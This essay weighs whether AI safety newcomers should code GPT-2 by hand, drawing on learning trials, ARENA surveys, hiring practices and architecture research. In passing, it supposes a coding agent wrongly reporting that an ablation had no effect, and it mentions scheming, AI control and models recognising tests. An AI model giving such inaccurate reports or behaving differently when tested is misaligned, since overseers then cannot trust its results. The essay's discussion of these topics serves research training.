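Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents need less input from the user. Some participants spent minutes composing a single question and rereading the instructions, and an agent would remove that reason to think. Their prediction seems likely to be right, and agents have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but the trial didn't test any. The quiz also came right after the tasks and had no code-writing questions, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later or whether they could write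 the code again.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports similar results from other research. In controlled experiments, AI help has repeatedly improved people's immediate performance, while their later performance without it stayed flat or fell. The outcome depends heavily on how the AI interacts with the learner. The paper also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. For the GPT-2 exercise, I would trust the direction of the trial's result much more than its size.

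The trial also shows how poorly a rule against using AI works without supervision, which people who study alone don't have. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Whether anyone still needs to write it by hand

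AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a safety researcher may never have to write an attention layer at work. The main reason to write one anyway is that somebody has to notice when the AI's code is wrong. If an agent reports that switching off a head had no effect on the model, the head may be unimportant, or the agent may have changed a copy of its output that the model never used. In both cases the logits stay the same and no error message appears. A person who has spent an evening on a similar bug is more likely to ask for a check, such as switching off all the heads in the layer and confirming that the logits change. In the trial, AI users fell furthest behind on debugging, which gives this argument some support.

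But supervising code takes reading, debugging and a grasp of the concepts, and it isn't obvious that any of these requires writing everything yourself. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes. Anthropic expects remembering syntax to matter less than designing whole systems. The group of AI users with the highest average score consisted of two people, who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions. An AI can also review another AI's work, and the hours saved by not writing everything yourself could go into experiments.

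Some teachers are trying to build courses around coding agents instead of excluding them. Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026) describes a spring 2026 course for students with a little programming experience. The course's organisers hypothesise that teaching the early stages of coding with agents amounts to teaching the core principles of software engineering and design. If they are right, students could learn to specify, divide up and check a program without typing most of it. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests a week of contributing to open-source packages alongside their maintainers, partly because people need good taste in software as AI writes more of it.

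The trial can't settle this because it compared people with and without AI, not writing code with studying finished code for the same length of time. A better test would have one group write GPT-2 by hand while another spent as many hours taking apart an AI-written version, breaking it and predicting the results. A month later, both groups would look for bugs in a model they hadn't seen before. If the second group did as well as the first, it would be hard to defend writing the model by hand as training for supervision.

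Nanda has people code GPT-2 once, early on, and then rely on AI for much of their research code. This is reasonable for now, because writing the model once takes only days, and someone who skips it may have no easy way to find out what they missed.

### Checks of understanding

Finished work is weaker evidence of skill when AI may have contributed. Programmers who use AI in place of practice can submit work as good as that of programmers who use it alongside practice, even though their skills differ. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who used AI alongside practice, though the data are observational.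 Learners can check their own skill by testing themselves without AI.

#### Rebuilding the model

The simplest test is to write the model again without looking at the old code. Someone who tries this the next morning may just remember the lines, so it's better to wait a week or two and change something. Thomas switched from PyTorch to JAX. A smaller change would be to have pairs of query heads share keys and values, so that the learner has to work out new shapes. Looking up the name of a function is fine, because a person can understand causal masks and still forget whether PyTorch calls it `tril` or `triu`.

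#### Predicting the effect of a bug

In this test, the learner changes one line of a working GPT-2 and writes down what will happen before running it. Some good changes have surprising results:

| Change | Correct prediction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the mask, so that each position sees only itself and later ones | "The capital of France is" and "The price of milk is" get the same next token | The last position can see only itself, and both texts end in "is" at position five |
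| Add 3 to all 768 numbers of `x` after the sixth layer | Nothing changes, apart from rounding | Every later step reads `x` through a layer norm, which subtracts the mean |
| Double `x` just after adding the embeddings | The first attention output stays almost the same, but what follows changes | Layer norm removes the doubling from attention's input, but the residual stream keeps it |
| Swap the results of two heads before the output matrix | The output changes | Each head has its own rows in that matrix; swapping those rows too would undo the change |

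A learner who gets the second one right could then predict what happens in a model with RMSNorm, where adding 3 does make a difference.

Finding a bug is harder than predicting the effect of a known one, and more like the debugging questions on which the trial's AI users did worst. A friend can plant the bug, or an AI can change one line without revealing which. The learner should explain why the line is wrong before fixing it, since they could find it without thinking by comparing the file with an old copy.

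#### Explaining each tensor

The learner can also go through the forward pass and explain what each array's axes mean and what a single row contains. Transformer Circuits has a similar exercise, which is to describe one attention head in detail in terms of its query, key, value and output matrices. Most code handles all the heads in a layer at once, so the learner can't complete that exercise by reading the code aloud.

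Nanda has people explain interpretability techniques to a language model that has a survey of the field in its context, then revise until the model finds no errors. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests presenting the explanation as someone else's and asking what that person missed. The same method works for explaining tensors, provided the learner writes the explanation before asking for help.

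Questions about the effect of a change are harder to answer from memorised definitions. For example, if you replace the third token of a five-token text, which attention scores change in the first layer? The whole third row changes because the third token has a new query, and the whole third column changes because it has a new key. The mask hides the third-column scores in the first two rows, so the first two positions give the same output as before. The fourth and fifth tokens keep their old queries, keys and values in the first layer but get new ones in the second, because their first-layer outputs depend on the third token.

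## What finishing it shows a learner and an employer

Hobbhahn thinks the main benefit of building a transformer is that anyone can try it and see whether they enjoy this kind of work and can do it. He also expects people to learn from the project and to have work they can show employers.

### Measuring yourself

In Hobbhahn's challenge, the learner codes attention and a transformer block, then uses them to build at least one of three models: a text classifier, a small BERT or a small GPT. Hobbhahn and his girlfriend trained their classifier to tell positive texts from negative ones and trained the other two on a news dataset. A model only has to be clearly better than random, so a GPT with its layer norms in the wrong place would probably pass. The pair checked their models by comparing test loss with an untrained network's and reading the predictions for one batch.

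Hobbhahn tentatively suggests 5 to 10 hours for attention and the transformer block, 5 for the classifier, and 5 to 10 each for BERT and GPT. The total is 20 to 35 hours, or 10 to 20 for someone who builds only the GPT. He didn't know whether these times were short or long, and he and his girlfriend worked as a pair and already knew PyTorch.

*Implementing a Transformer from scratch in PyTorch* records about 60 hours of work by a learner who already had two to three years of machine learning experience, almost all of it with images. That total includes a ten-minute break with each half hour of work, so the working time was nearer 45 hours. The project was also larger than building a GPT, because an encoder-decoder transformer has more parts. Understanding the concepts took 10 to 15 of the 60 hours, and writing code for the dataset took about five.

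Hobbhahn gives more weight to how the work feels than to how many hours it takes, because a single bug can add hours at random. He suggests asking yourself whether the tutorials seem obvious, whether you know what every dimension of every array means, and whether you can follow PyTorch's own code and see why it differs from yours. He also suggests asking whether the project feels like "just another neural network" or like something new and hard.

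His own problems were mostly practical. PyTorch fills its layers with random weights, so he had to set the weights by hand before he could compare his attention code with the library's. PyTorch also transposes and reshapes arrays internally, so some of his correct code gave different results. He found preparing text more awkward than preparing images.

The couple's first models were also too small. They had hoped to save time, but most of the computation was in the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. With a width of 128 and GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, that layer has 6.4 million weights and a transformer layer has about 200,000, so going from two layers to four would add only about 6% to the multiplications. Hobbhahn says extra width also adds little computation, but doubling the width would double the size of the final layer.

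#### Is comfort a sign that you should apply?

Hobbhahn writes that finding the project very comfortable might be a sign to apply for technical alignment jobs. He suggests that learners who find it hard practise for a while first.

How comfortable someone finds the project depends a lot on what they have already seen, and a person who has just watched Karpathy build a GPT may find everything obvious. The learner with the 60-hour log finished without looking at anyone's transformer code, although they did ask someone for help with concepts and bugs. They called the project the most intellectually challenging they could remember, so by Hobbhahn's rule they should have waited. But their persistence with unfamiliar material seems at least as relevant to research as finding the project easy.

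Waiting to feel comfortable would also hold back people who underrate themselves. After its 2026 rounds, ARENA asked participants how accurately they had judged their own knowledge five weeks earlier. After the first round, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. After the second, ARENA reports that most thought they had been about right, a significant minority too low, and only two too high.

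Candidates usually lose little by applying early, and Hobbhahn mentions applying as another way to find out where you stand. According to *Careers at Apollo*, the first stage at Apollo Research, which he now runs, is a CV and a few questions, and rejected candidates can reapply after six months. However, an early rejection may teach them nothing. Hobbhahn hoped that a visible project would help employers point out a candidate's weaknesses, but Apollo Research doesn't give feedback on CVs or screening calls.

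### What employers look for

Employers want to see projects. For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. They strongly advised job hunters to work in public, by writing posts and sharing useful things they've built, because employers need evidence that a person can do the work and is proactive and reasonable. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organisations want people who can lead work independently, and that a few impressive projects can substitute for years of experience.

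A transformer that thousands of others have built is unlikely to count as an impressive project. The competition is strong. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships in the field accept under 3% of applicants, and 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably complete one in 2026.

Employers also trust people they know more than they trust a portfolio. MATS Research, which runs one of these fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Interviews, credentials and even publications were weaker signals. Organisations have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they are reluctant to take risks. Some interviewees said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can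 do research independently, so a 35-hour solo project is even less likely to show it.

MATS Research offers fellowships and BlueDot offers courses, so both have an interest here. But the MATS interviews also offer some support for the exercise, since interviewees still considered bootcamp-style technical training important and said that senior engineers spot poorly designed AI code that juniors often accept. They expected demand for junior technical work to shrink within two to five years.

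Job adverts ask for experience closer to the work itself. Google DeepMind says its safety team has no single type of candidate in mind, but its advert *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years in software development or machine learning and prefers people who have trained large models. Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates. Its advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (closed October 2025) asks for experience of running experiments on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims), AI control or evaluations, and of steering language models, for example by prompting or fine-tuning. Apollo also says in the advert that it isn't hiring for interpretability, the field in which knowing GPT-2's internals helps most.

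### Do interviews include a transformer?

Apollo Research apparently does not test applicants on implementing a transformer. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* lists a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews, all close to real tasks, with no general coding puzzles. To prepare, it recommends building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect, a software library for testing models. Hobbhahn, now at Apollo, proposed a different practice project in 2022. METR's *Careers* lists a code screen, take-home tests, technical interviews and a work trial of about two days, but does not say what the tests contain.

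The clearest example of a transformer interview question comes from OpenAI. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, describes one candidate's experience in its *OpenAI Research Engineer Interview Guide*. The candidate received about 300 lines of transformer code with four marked sections, each containing a bug. After fixing all four, the candidate had to add a KV cache.

PracHub's *Debug transformer and train classifier* describes a similar question, in which a transformer fails four unit tests. 1point3acres' *Machine Learning Engineering Tech Phone Screen at openai* also lists transformer debugging. These anonymous reports may all describe the same question, and they concern general engineering jobs, not safety jobs in particular. OpenAI's *Interview guide* says only that assessments vary by team and may include pair coding, take-home projects and technical tests.

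Someone who has debugged their own GPT-2 would be well prepared for the first half of the question. The second half could still surprise them, because most versions of the exercise leave out the cache. With a cache, the program feeds in only the newest token, and two pieces of otherwise correct code break:

- Code that numbers positions from zero gives every new token the first row of the position table.
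- The scores now form a single row, with one query and many keys. A triangular mask built to fit that row hides everything except the first token.

Neither mistake raises an error. Comparing the logits with and without the cache would reveal both.

### What a finished repository proves

Public solutions, such as Karpathy's minGPT and the answers in ARENA's notebook, have always made a repository weaker evidence of skill, because a learner can copy them. AI has made the problem worse because it can write a version that doesn't match any published one.

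Suppose half the applicants for a job can debug a transformer without help. If 90% of them have posted a working GPT-2, and only 20% of those who can't debug one have, an applicant who has posted one has an 82% chance of being able to debug it. If AI tools raise the 20% to 80%, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the original 50%.

Anthropic's own hiring test weakened in much the same way. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume) describes a take-home task for engineers who make code run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 people completed it, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of them. By May 2025, over half of candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best human score within the two-hour limit.

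Hume recalls that even earlier, in 2023, the early Claude models could answer many of Anthropic's live interview questions because the models' knowledge covered the common tasks involved. Few programming exercises are better documented than implementing GPT-2. The new take-home test uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, and Hume regrets that it resembles the job less than the old one did.

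The take-home test allows AI, but that is an exception. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* bans AI from take-home tests and live interviews unless the company says otherwise. Having written the model yourself could still help in a live interview, since the interviewer can ask why a line is there and what would happen without it.

A repository shows more if it contains something the tutorials don't, such as a small experiment with a sensible control. A record of mistakes, like the one in the 60-hour log, helps too. An AI could invent such a log, but an interviewer could easily ask about it.

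### How ARENA's participants did

The closest thing to outcome data comes from ARENA, whose participants build GPT-2 during a four-to-five-week course. ARENA surveys them before the course and on its last day. In the ratings below, participants scored their own skills out of 10.

| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September–October 2025 | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
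| Applications | About 280 | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Chose transformers and interpretability as favourite part | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Estimated time to learn that week's material alone | 3.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
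| Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end | 4 | None reported | 6 |

In its eighth round, ARENA also asked participants how confident they were about building a one-layer transformer from scratch. The average rose from 6.6 to 9.2, with 16 of the 26 participants giving themselves a 10, though many had already felt fairly able to do it before they arrived. Average confidence in interpretability rose by the same 2.6 points but ended nearly three points lower, so participants didn't feel as able to study a transformer as to build one.

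One participant said of the day spent building GPT-2, "I learned months of work in just a few hours". The group was more modest, estimating that the whole week on transformers and interpretability was equivalent to 2.4 weeks of studying alone. Some participants found that week too intense and said that they and others had only got about halfway through the material.

Self-ratings are an unreliable measure of skill. ARENA acknowledges that participants may have rated themselves too high at the start, before they learned how much they didn't know, which would understate their gains. The ratings could also overstate the gains, because participants gave the final ones at the end of an enjoyable course and the surveys included no building or debugging tasks to check them against.

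The job figures are even weaker evidence of what the course achieved. All six people with confirmed jobs in the eighth round had arranged them before the course began. The four in the sixth round included people continuing work they already did. Two participants in the eighth round were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA or its shared London office, and one in the seventh was in a similar position. The surveys ended on the last day of the course, so they did not count any jobs that came later.

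ARENA also selects people who were likely to do well anyway. Selection for the eighth round included a coding test and interviews, and fewer than 5% of applicants went on to complete the programme. Twelve of the 26 participants held or were studying for a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The three reports have no comparison group. A fairer test would compare people who only just got in with people who only just missed out, a year or two later.

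Even that comparison would measure the effect of the whole course, and GPT-2 takes up about a day of it. Participants also study reinforcement learning and evaluations, do a project of their own, hear from researchers and meet possible employers. When participants in the sixth round named the most valuable thing they had gained, ARENA counted 14 mentions of personal connections and 11 of technical skills. In the eighth round, it counted 12 mentions of connections and 18 of skills. Employers rely heavily on references, so the connections could explain any advantage in finding a job.

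### Students who trained a model without writing one

A Finnish study has the opposite problem, because it isolates training a small model but leaves out the programming. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) gave first-year computing students a browser tool that trains a small transformer on their own laptops. The students picked a text collection and a model size, watched the output change from random characters to more coherent text, and wrote down what they noticed. Their course hadn't covered machine learning yet.

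Before and after this homework, 162 students explained why language models sometimes produce false or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English, fell from 37 to 10. The same students answered both times, but Pope and Tedre used a statistical test meant for two separate groups. The increase in students blaming the training data is large enough that it would also be significant under a paired test.

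The study had no control group, so some students may have improved by looking up the answer or by thinking about the same question twice. The tool also shows whether the chosen text collection is large enough for the model, which makes "too little data" an obvious answer. That is often the right explanation for a model with a few million parameters, but it explains much less about why a commercial chatbot invents a reference.

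For someone deciding whether to write GPT-2, the study mainly supports training a small model and watching what happens. The students changed their explanations after a short homework task that didn't involve coding attention or loading weights. Pope and Tedre didn't test whether students who also wrote the model would understand more.

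## The case that it is overvalued, and the replies

Critics have complaints besides GPT-2's age and how easily AI can now write its code. The most detailed ones come from people who know the exercise well, and several of them still think newcomers should do it.

### It trains the wrong skills

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, published in 2026, argues that ARENA should replace its exercises with short research projects. Its author, a research manager at MATS writing in a personal capacity, has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA. The author thinks ARENA is valuable but teaches skills the field isn't short of. Its exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests, whereas researchers have to decide what to test, design the experiment, set up the computers and direct the AI that writes their code.

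Writing GPT-2 fits this description better than almost any other exercise, because the learner knows in advance that a correct program exists and what numbers it should produce. Someone has no such numbers when investigating whether a chatbot behaves differently if it suspects it is being tested. They must choose a model, write prompts and define "differently", and a week of work may show nothing.

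The author would keep roughly the same length but change the content. The table compares the proposal with the programme ARENA announced for October and November 2026.

| Week | ARENA, autumn 2026 | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Deep learning fundamentals | Research engineering, such as coding with AI and estimating computing needs, plus project management |
| 1 | Transformers and interpretability, including GPT-2 | Interpretability project |
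| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations project |
| 3 | Evaluations | Project on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| 4 | Research project | A topic of choice, or open-source software |

Participants in programmes like MATS would each mentor a project for a week as low-stakes practice. People who said they had attended would have to share what they produced, so that other programmes could judge the work itself.

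The notebooks could become an entry requirement, checked by an automated quiz. For a one-week interpretability sprint at a university, the author imagines 30 questions on four notebooks, with a pass mark of 80%. This would move the GPT-2 exercise to before the course, though people could pass the quiz without writing any code. That wouldn't trouble the author, who thinks a learner can get most of a notebook's value without finishing it. The author got to two of the five later interpretability notebooks as a participant, and skimmed the rest well enough to help others as a teaching assistant.

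#### Does ARENA teach or select?

The proposal also argues that ARENA benefits the field mainly as a signal to other programmes. Many participants have done safety research before they arrive. At least four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA held in Oxford, went on to selective fellowships, but the author suspects they would have got in anyway.

JamesH, who helps run ARENA, replied in the comments that the ARBOx results could just as well mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. In unpublished work on applicants close to the cut-off, ARENA also found that attending affected what they did next. JamesH concedes that signalling could explain this too.

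Another commenter pointed out that ARENA adds nothing to the signal of a completed MATS fellowship, so people who do ARENA after MATS can't be doing it for the signal. The author replied that needing ARENA after MATS might even look bad, which would make signalling a still less likely motive.

A member of ARBOx's staff cited its surveys, in which participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that the course had helped them develop technical skills. Statements about signalling scored much lower. Participants with more research experience didn't seem to find the course less useful. As the staff member acknowledges, these are self-reports from the end of a course, and participants may be reluctant to say that they took the course for its prestige.

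#### Would projects work better?

The author and JamesH agree that the main open question is whether four weeks of projects would help people more than four weeks of exercises. JamesH expects that projects would, provided participants already knew ARENA's material. But he thinks a programme with that requirement would struggle to find applicants, because people generally find it hard to work through the material alone. Another commenter calculated that at one notebook a fortnight, qualifying would take most of a year.

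A third commenter doubted that the projects would stay open-ended. Participants would be rusty and would probably redo the relevant exercises first, so the organisers would have to supply projects of about 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. The organisers would also still need teaching assistants, because tooling problems can take hours to solve. This would bring back much of the structure the proposal is meant to remove.

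The harshest comment comes from someone who did ARENA and later MATS. They write that the mental training from solving set problems "has not transferred into doing better research for me to a significant extent". They know excellent interpretability researchers who never did anything like the notebooks, and they think coding agents can now handle most of the details. They valued ARENA most for the confidence, the friends, the validation of getting in, and the contact with researchers.

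Yet the same person says that learning how transformers work and a few parts of the interpretability material matter much more than the rest, and that most of the really valuable content would fit into a week. That is a much stronger criticism of the five-week course than of the GPT-2 exercise, which takes about a day.

ARENA has since moved slightly towards the proposal while keeping its exercises. It announced five new exercise sets on alignment science, each meant to take one or two days. In its summer 2026 round, it ran a hackathon as well as the final project week, and participants liked having two chances to do their own project. One of their most common requests was for material on how to work with coding agents, which is also part of the proposal's week zero. The autumn programme still listed "building your own GPT-2".

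### It delays research

Learners can't know which basics they will need until they are working on a project. Choosing good problems also takes longer to learn than coding, because it can take months to find out whether an idea was any good. On this view, every extra week of preparation postpones the part of the training that takes longest. Nanda argues this way in his 2025 advice to newcomers, though he also tells them to write GPT-2.

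He wants people to learn the minimum as fast as they can and pick up the rest by doing research. The basics should take at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Learners should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to review what went wrong. After that, they should take on more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the idea at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising.

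Coding a simple transformer is one of several essentials within the 200 hours. Learners should also understand activation patching and linear probes well enough to code them for a small model. They should be able to use sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into parts that are easier to interpret, and to find the texts that most strongly activate a given part of a model. They also need practice with experiments and should read at least a few papers.

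If writing a GPT takes 10 to 20 hours, as Hobbhahn estimated, it uses 5% to 10% of Nanda's 200-hour budget. A version that takes 45 hours, like the one in the learner's log, uses more than a fifth. The delay is more serious for people with jobs. At ten hours a week, the full budget takes 20 weeks, and a 45-hour transformer takes more than a month of that. Nanda allows part-time learners longer, but these learners have the most reason to choose a short version and stop when it works.

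He thinks reading is the more common cause of delay. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people with an academic background often feel they must read at least 20 papers before doing anything. Others think they need a mathematics degree, when they mostly need a good feel for linear algebra and some basic probability. He recommended learning the basics from ARENA's tutorials, then choosing an interesting paper, replicating it and trying to extend it. The aim is to learn something, and people will have done so even if they find after two weeks that the idea was bad.

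Nanda also advises learning skills in order of how quickly they give feedback. This puts the GPT-2 exercise near the start, because learners can compare their model with the reference implementation in seconds. Once the logits match, polishing the code gives little more feedback, so the same advice favors moving on to other skills.

The former participant who criticised ARENA's exercises would go further and learn things only when a project calls for them. They think a researcher who badly needed the skills from one of ARENA's weeks could learn the core in about a week. Learning on demand works well when the gap is obvious, as it is to someone who has to train a model by reinforcement learning and doesn't know how. But a researcher who patches the wrong array gets a plausible number and may not realise there is anything to learn.

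Nanda bases his limit on experience, not on a comparison of people who prepared for different lengths of time. By the time of the interview he had supervised about 50 people. Many of them came through an application process he calls unusually demanding, so they probably learn faster than most. He also says that his curriculum is meant to start people on independent research. Most industry labs expect considerably more engineering skill, which takes much longer than a month to acquire.

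### Architecture explains little about behaviour

A newly initialised GPT-2 runs the same code as OpenAI's trained GPT-2, but only the trained model can write a sentence. The difference is in the weights, which the learner downloads without having to understand them.

The boldest version of this objection comes from jbetker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He reports that, with enough weights and training time, nearly every model trained on the same data ends up behaving the same way, even when the designs are very different. He concludes that the dataset determines behaviour, and that architecture only affects how efficiently a model learns it. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) argues more cautiously that the general shape of the curve relating loss to training scale comes mainly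 from the data, while the exact numbers also depend on the type of model.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Amodei writes that people choose a model's architecture, broad type of data and training method, much as a gardener chooses a species and a trellis. He adds that the mechanisms behind the model's thinking emerge in training, and that people understand them poorly.

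#### What happens when only the architecture changes

The best evidence for the objection comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer and two models that work without its kind of attention, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token, as does RWKV, a modern recurrent network. All three models were about the size of GPT-2 small and were trained on the same text in the same order, around two billion tokens in total. The researchers repeated this with six random seeds.

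They then compared the log-probabilities the models gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93, even between different architectures. It would be hard to tell from those probabilities alone which model had attention heads.

The result is stronger evidence that architecture matters little than that data determines everything. Michaelov and colleagues also found the same pattern of learning in models trained on two different datasets, although this was a mild test because both datasets are large and contain a lot of ordinary English. A correlation of 0.93 leaves up to 14% of the variation unexplained. The probabilities of single words in everyday sentences are also weak evidence of whether a model would deceive someone.

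Similar outputs could also come from different computations. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare transformers with Mamba models and found that most of their features, meaning directions in the activations that stand for something recognisable, were similar. Mamba also had its own version of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. But Mamba stored a token's information at the next token's position, so a researcher who patched it at the position where a transformer keeps that information could miss it.

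*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports much less agreement. It finds that Mamba and transformer circuits have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their function, and that just 5% of features transfer between the two architectures. The two papers measure similarity differently, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it is a reason not to assume that models with similar outputs work alike inside.

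#### A program and the machine that runs it

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, offers an analogy in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that answers much of the objection. He compares a model's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its architecture to the machine that runs the program. Knowing the machine doesn't reveal what the program does, but working that out from the program's code requires knowing what each instruction makes the machine do.

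Attention sinks show how the two are related. Many transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this partly to the causal mask and the softmax. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the head has to put the spare weight on some token. The first token is suitable because every later position can attend to it and it never receives information from any other token.

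The architecture therefore makes a sink likely but doesn't determine how a particular model produces one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to its query biases, the first MLP's processing of the position embedding, and the matrices that make the keys. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or moves the sink.

A learner who has written attention can see why the query bias matters even though the key bias has no effect. The query bias is multiplied by each key, so it can raise one token's score for every query. Suppose ten tokens have equal scores and the bias adds 3 to the first token's score. That token's share of the attention rises from 10% to e³ / (e³ + 9), or about 69%. The code allows this, but whether it happens depends on the trained weights.

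The architecture also helps explain why language models often fail when asked to repeat a word many times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the neurons involved in marking the first token for the attention sink also respond to repeated tokens. In a text of one repeated token, the first attention layer can't distinguish the repetitions from a single token. In a model with rotary positions, this is because every position has the same value vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. GPT-2's position embeddings make its value vectors differ, so this argument doesn't apply to it exactly.

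Both examples concern odd side effects of attention. No one can tell from the forward pass whether a model will lie, flatter its users or cheat on a test. People have also been badly wrong when predicting ability from architecture. As recently as 2023, many were confident that the design of language models would keep them from ever doing well on new mathematical problems. The objection is right about anyone who expects GPT-2's code to explain what a chatbot does, but it is much weaker against people who want to study a model's weights and activations, because they need to know how the model uses those numbers.

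### Much safety work never opens a model

People who evaluate AI systems often send prompts to a company's server and study the text it returns. Without access to the weights, they can't patch activations. In the evaluations week that ARENA describes, participants work out what could go wrong, generate test questions with a language model, and build and test agents. None of this requires knowing how a query differs from a key. One participant in that round asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting.

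Implementing a transformer is even less relevant to governance work. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps in Europe and splits them into a technical track and one for people going into policy, strategy or operations. Someone drafting rules for open-weight models should know that anyone who has the weights can train them further, perhaps to remove safeguards, but they can learn that from a page of explanation.

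Nanda gives this objection some support, even though he works on interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that the field attracts a disproportionate share of newcomers, partly because its puzzles appeal to technical people and its teaching materials are good. People who have no preference between fields should probably choose a more neglected one. Cody Rushing, whom he mentored, now works on AI control at Redwood Research, studying how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their users.

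In the same interview, though, Nanda suggested that someone struggling to get into any safety field might benefit from learning some interpretability. It teaches technical skills, and a beginner can start without a team or much computing power. This is a reasonable case for a person who can't yet code experiments. Others have to weigh the benefit against practice in the field they want to enter. Apollo Research, for example, tells applicants to prepare by building evaluations.

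The boundary between these fields also moves. A company can use a linear probe to check a model's activations for signs that a request is harmful, and Nanda thinks this takes little enough compute to run on every request. He also hopes interpretability can show whether a model represents its situation as a test, which would matter to anyone who relies on test results. An evaluator who works on either question will need to know what a residual stream is.

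Put together, the arguments suggest different amounts of the exercise for different work:

| Intended work | How much to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | The forward pass and the match with GPT-2, carefully | Any array in the model may become the thing under study |
| Probes and steering | The forward pass, quickly | The researcher has to choose a layer and a position |
| Fine-tuning, including models given a flaw on purpose so that researchers can study it | The training step first | Matching GPT-2's logits teaches nothing about training runs |
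| Evaluations and AI control | Optional, after building an evaluation | Most of the work uses the model's text |
| Governance and strategy | None of the code | An explanation, or a browser tool that trains a small model, covers what they need |

Evidence from people who skipped the exercise is thin. The excellent researchers the former ARENA participant mentions show that it isn't necessary, even in interpretability. But people who skipped it and then got stuck are much less likely to be noticed. None of the commenters on the proposal says they regret skipping it.

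The closest evidence of regret may be the eight of 26 participants in ARENA's summer round who came from safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA describes people like them as wanting to deepen their machine-learning skills, and they spent as much as five weeks on the program, which suggests they felt they were missing something. But that could have been reinforcement learning or evaluations as easily as transformers.

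### Facts, learners and hours

An experiment could settle some of these disputes. The main one is whether writing GPT-2 speeds up later research. A fellowship could randomly assign half its new members to spend their first 20 hours writing GPT-2 while the other half started their projects at once. After three months, judges who didn't know which group each member was in could compare the projects and count the errors in the code. ARENA's unpublished comparison can't settle this question because it concerns the whole course.

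The former participant expects little benefit, partly because research on learning has generally found that skills transfer poorly between domains. That is a good reason to doubt that matching logits improves someone's judgement about which experiments to run, but a weaker reason to doubt that debugging one transformer makes someone faster at debugging another, since the tasks are so similar.

Other disputes are about who the learner is. The proposal's author sees ARENA's participants as people midway through their training who could already do a solid week-long project. JamesH worries about people at an earlier stage, who would need close mentoring. Both could be right about the people they have in mind. A physics doctoral student who has never used PyTorch and a software engineer who has just finished a fellowship can apply for the same place, but only the student is likely to learn much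 from writing an attention layer.

The remaining differences are about how much time to spend. Nanda would fit the exercise into a month along with everything else, and the former participant would fit all the most valuable material into a week. Neither recommends spending a whole summer on it. A 20-hour version saves as much time as it takes if it later saves ten minutes a day for 120 working days. An interpretability researcher could reach that within a year even if the benefit were small, but someone who looks inside a model twice a year never would.
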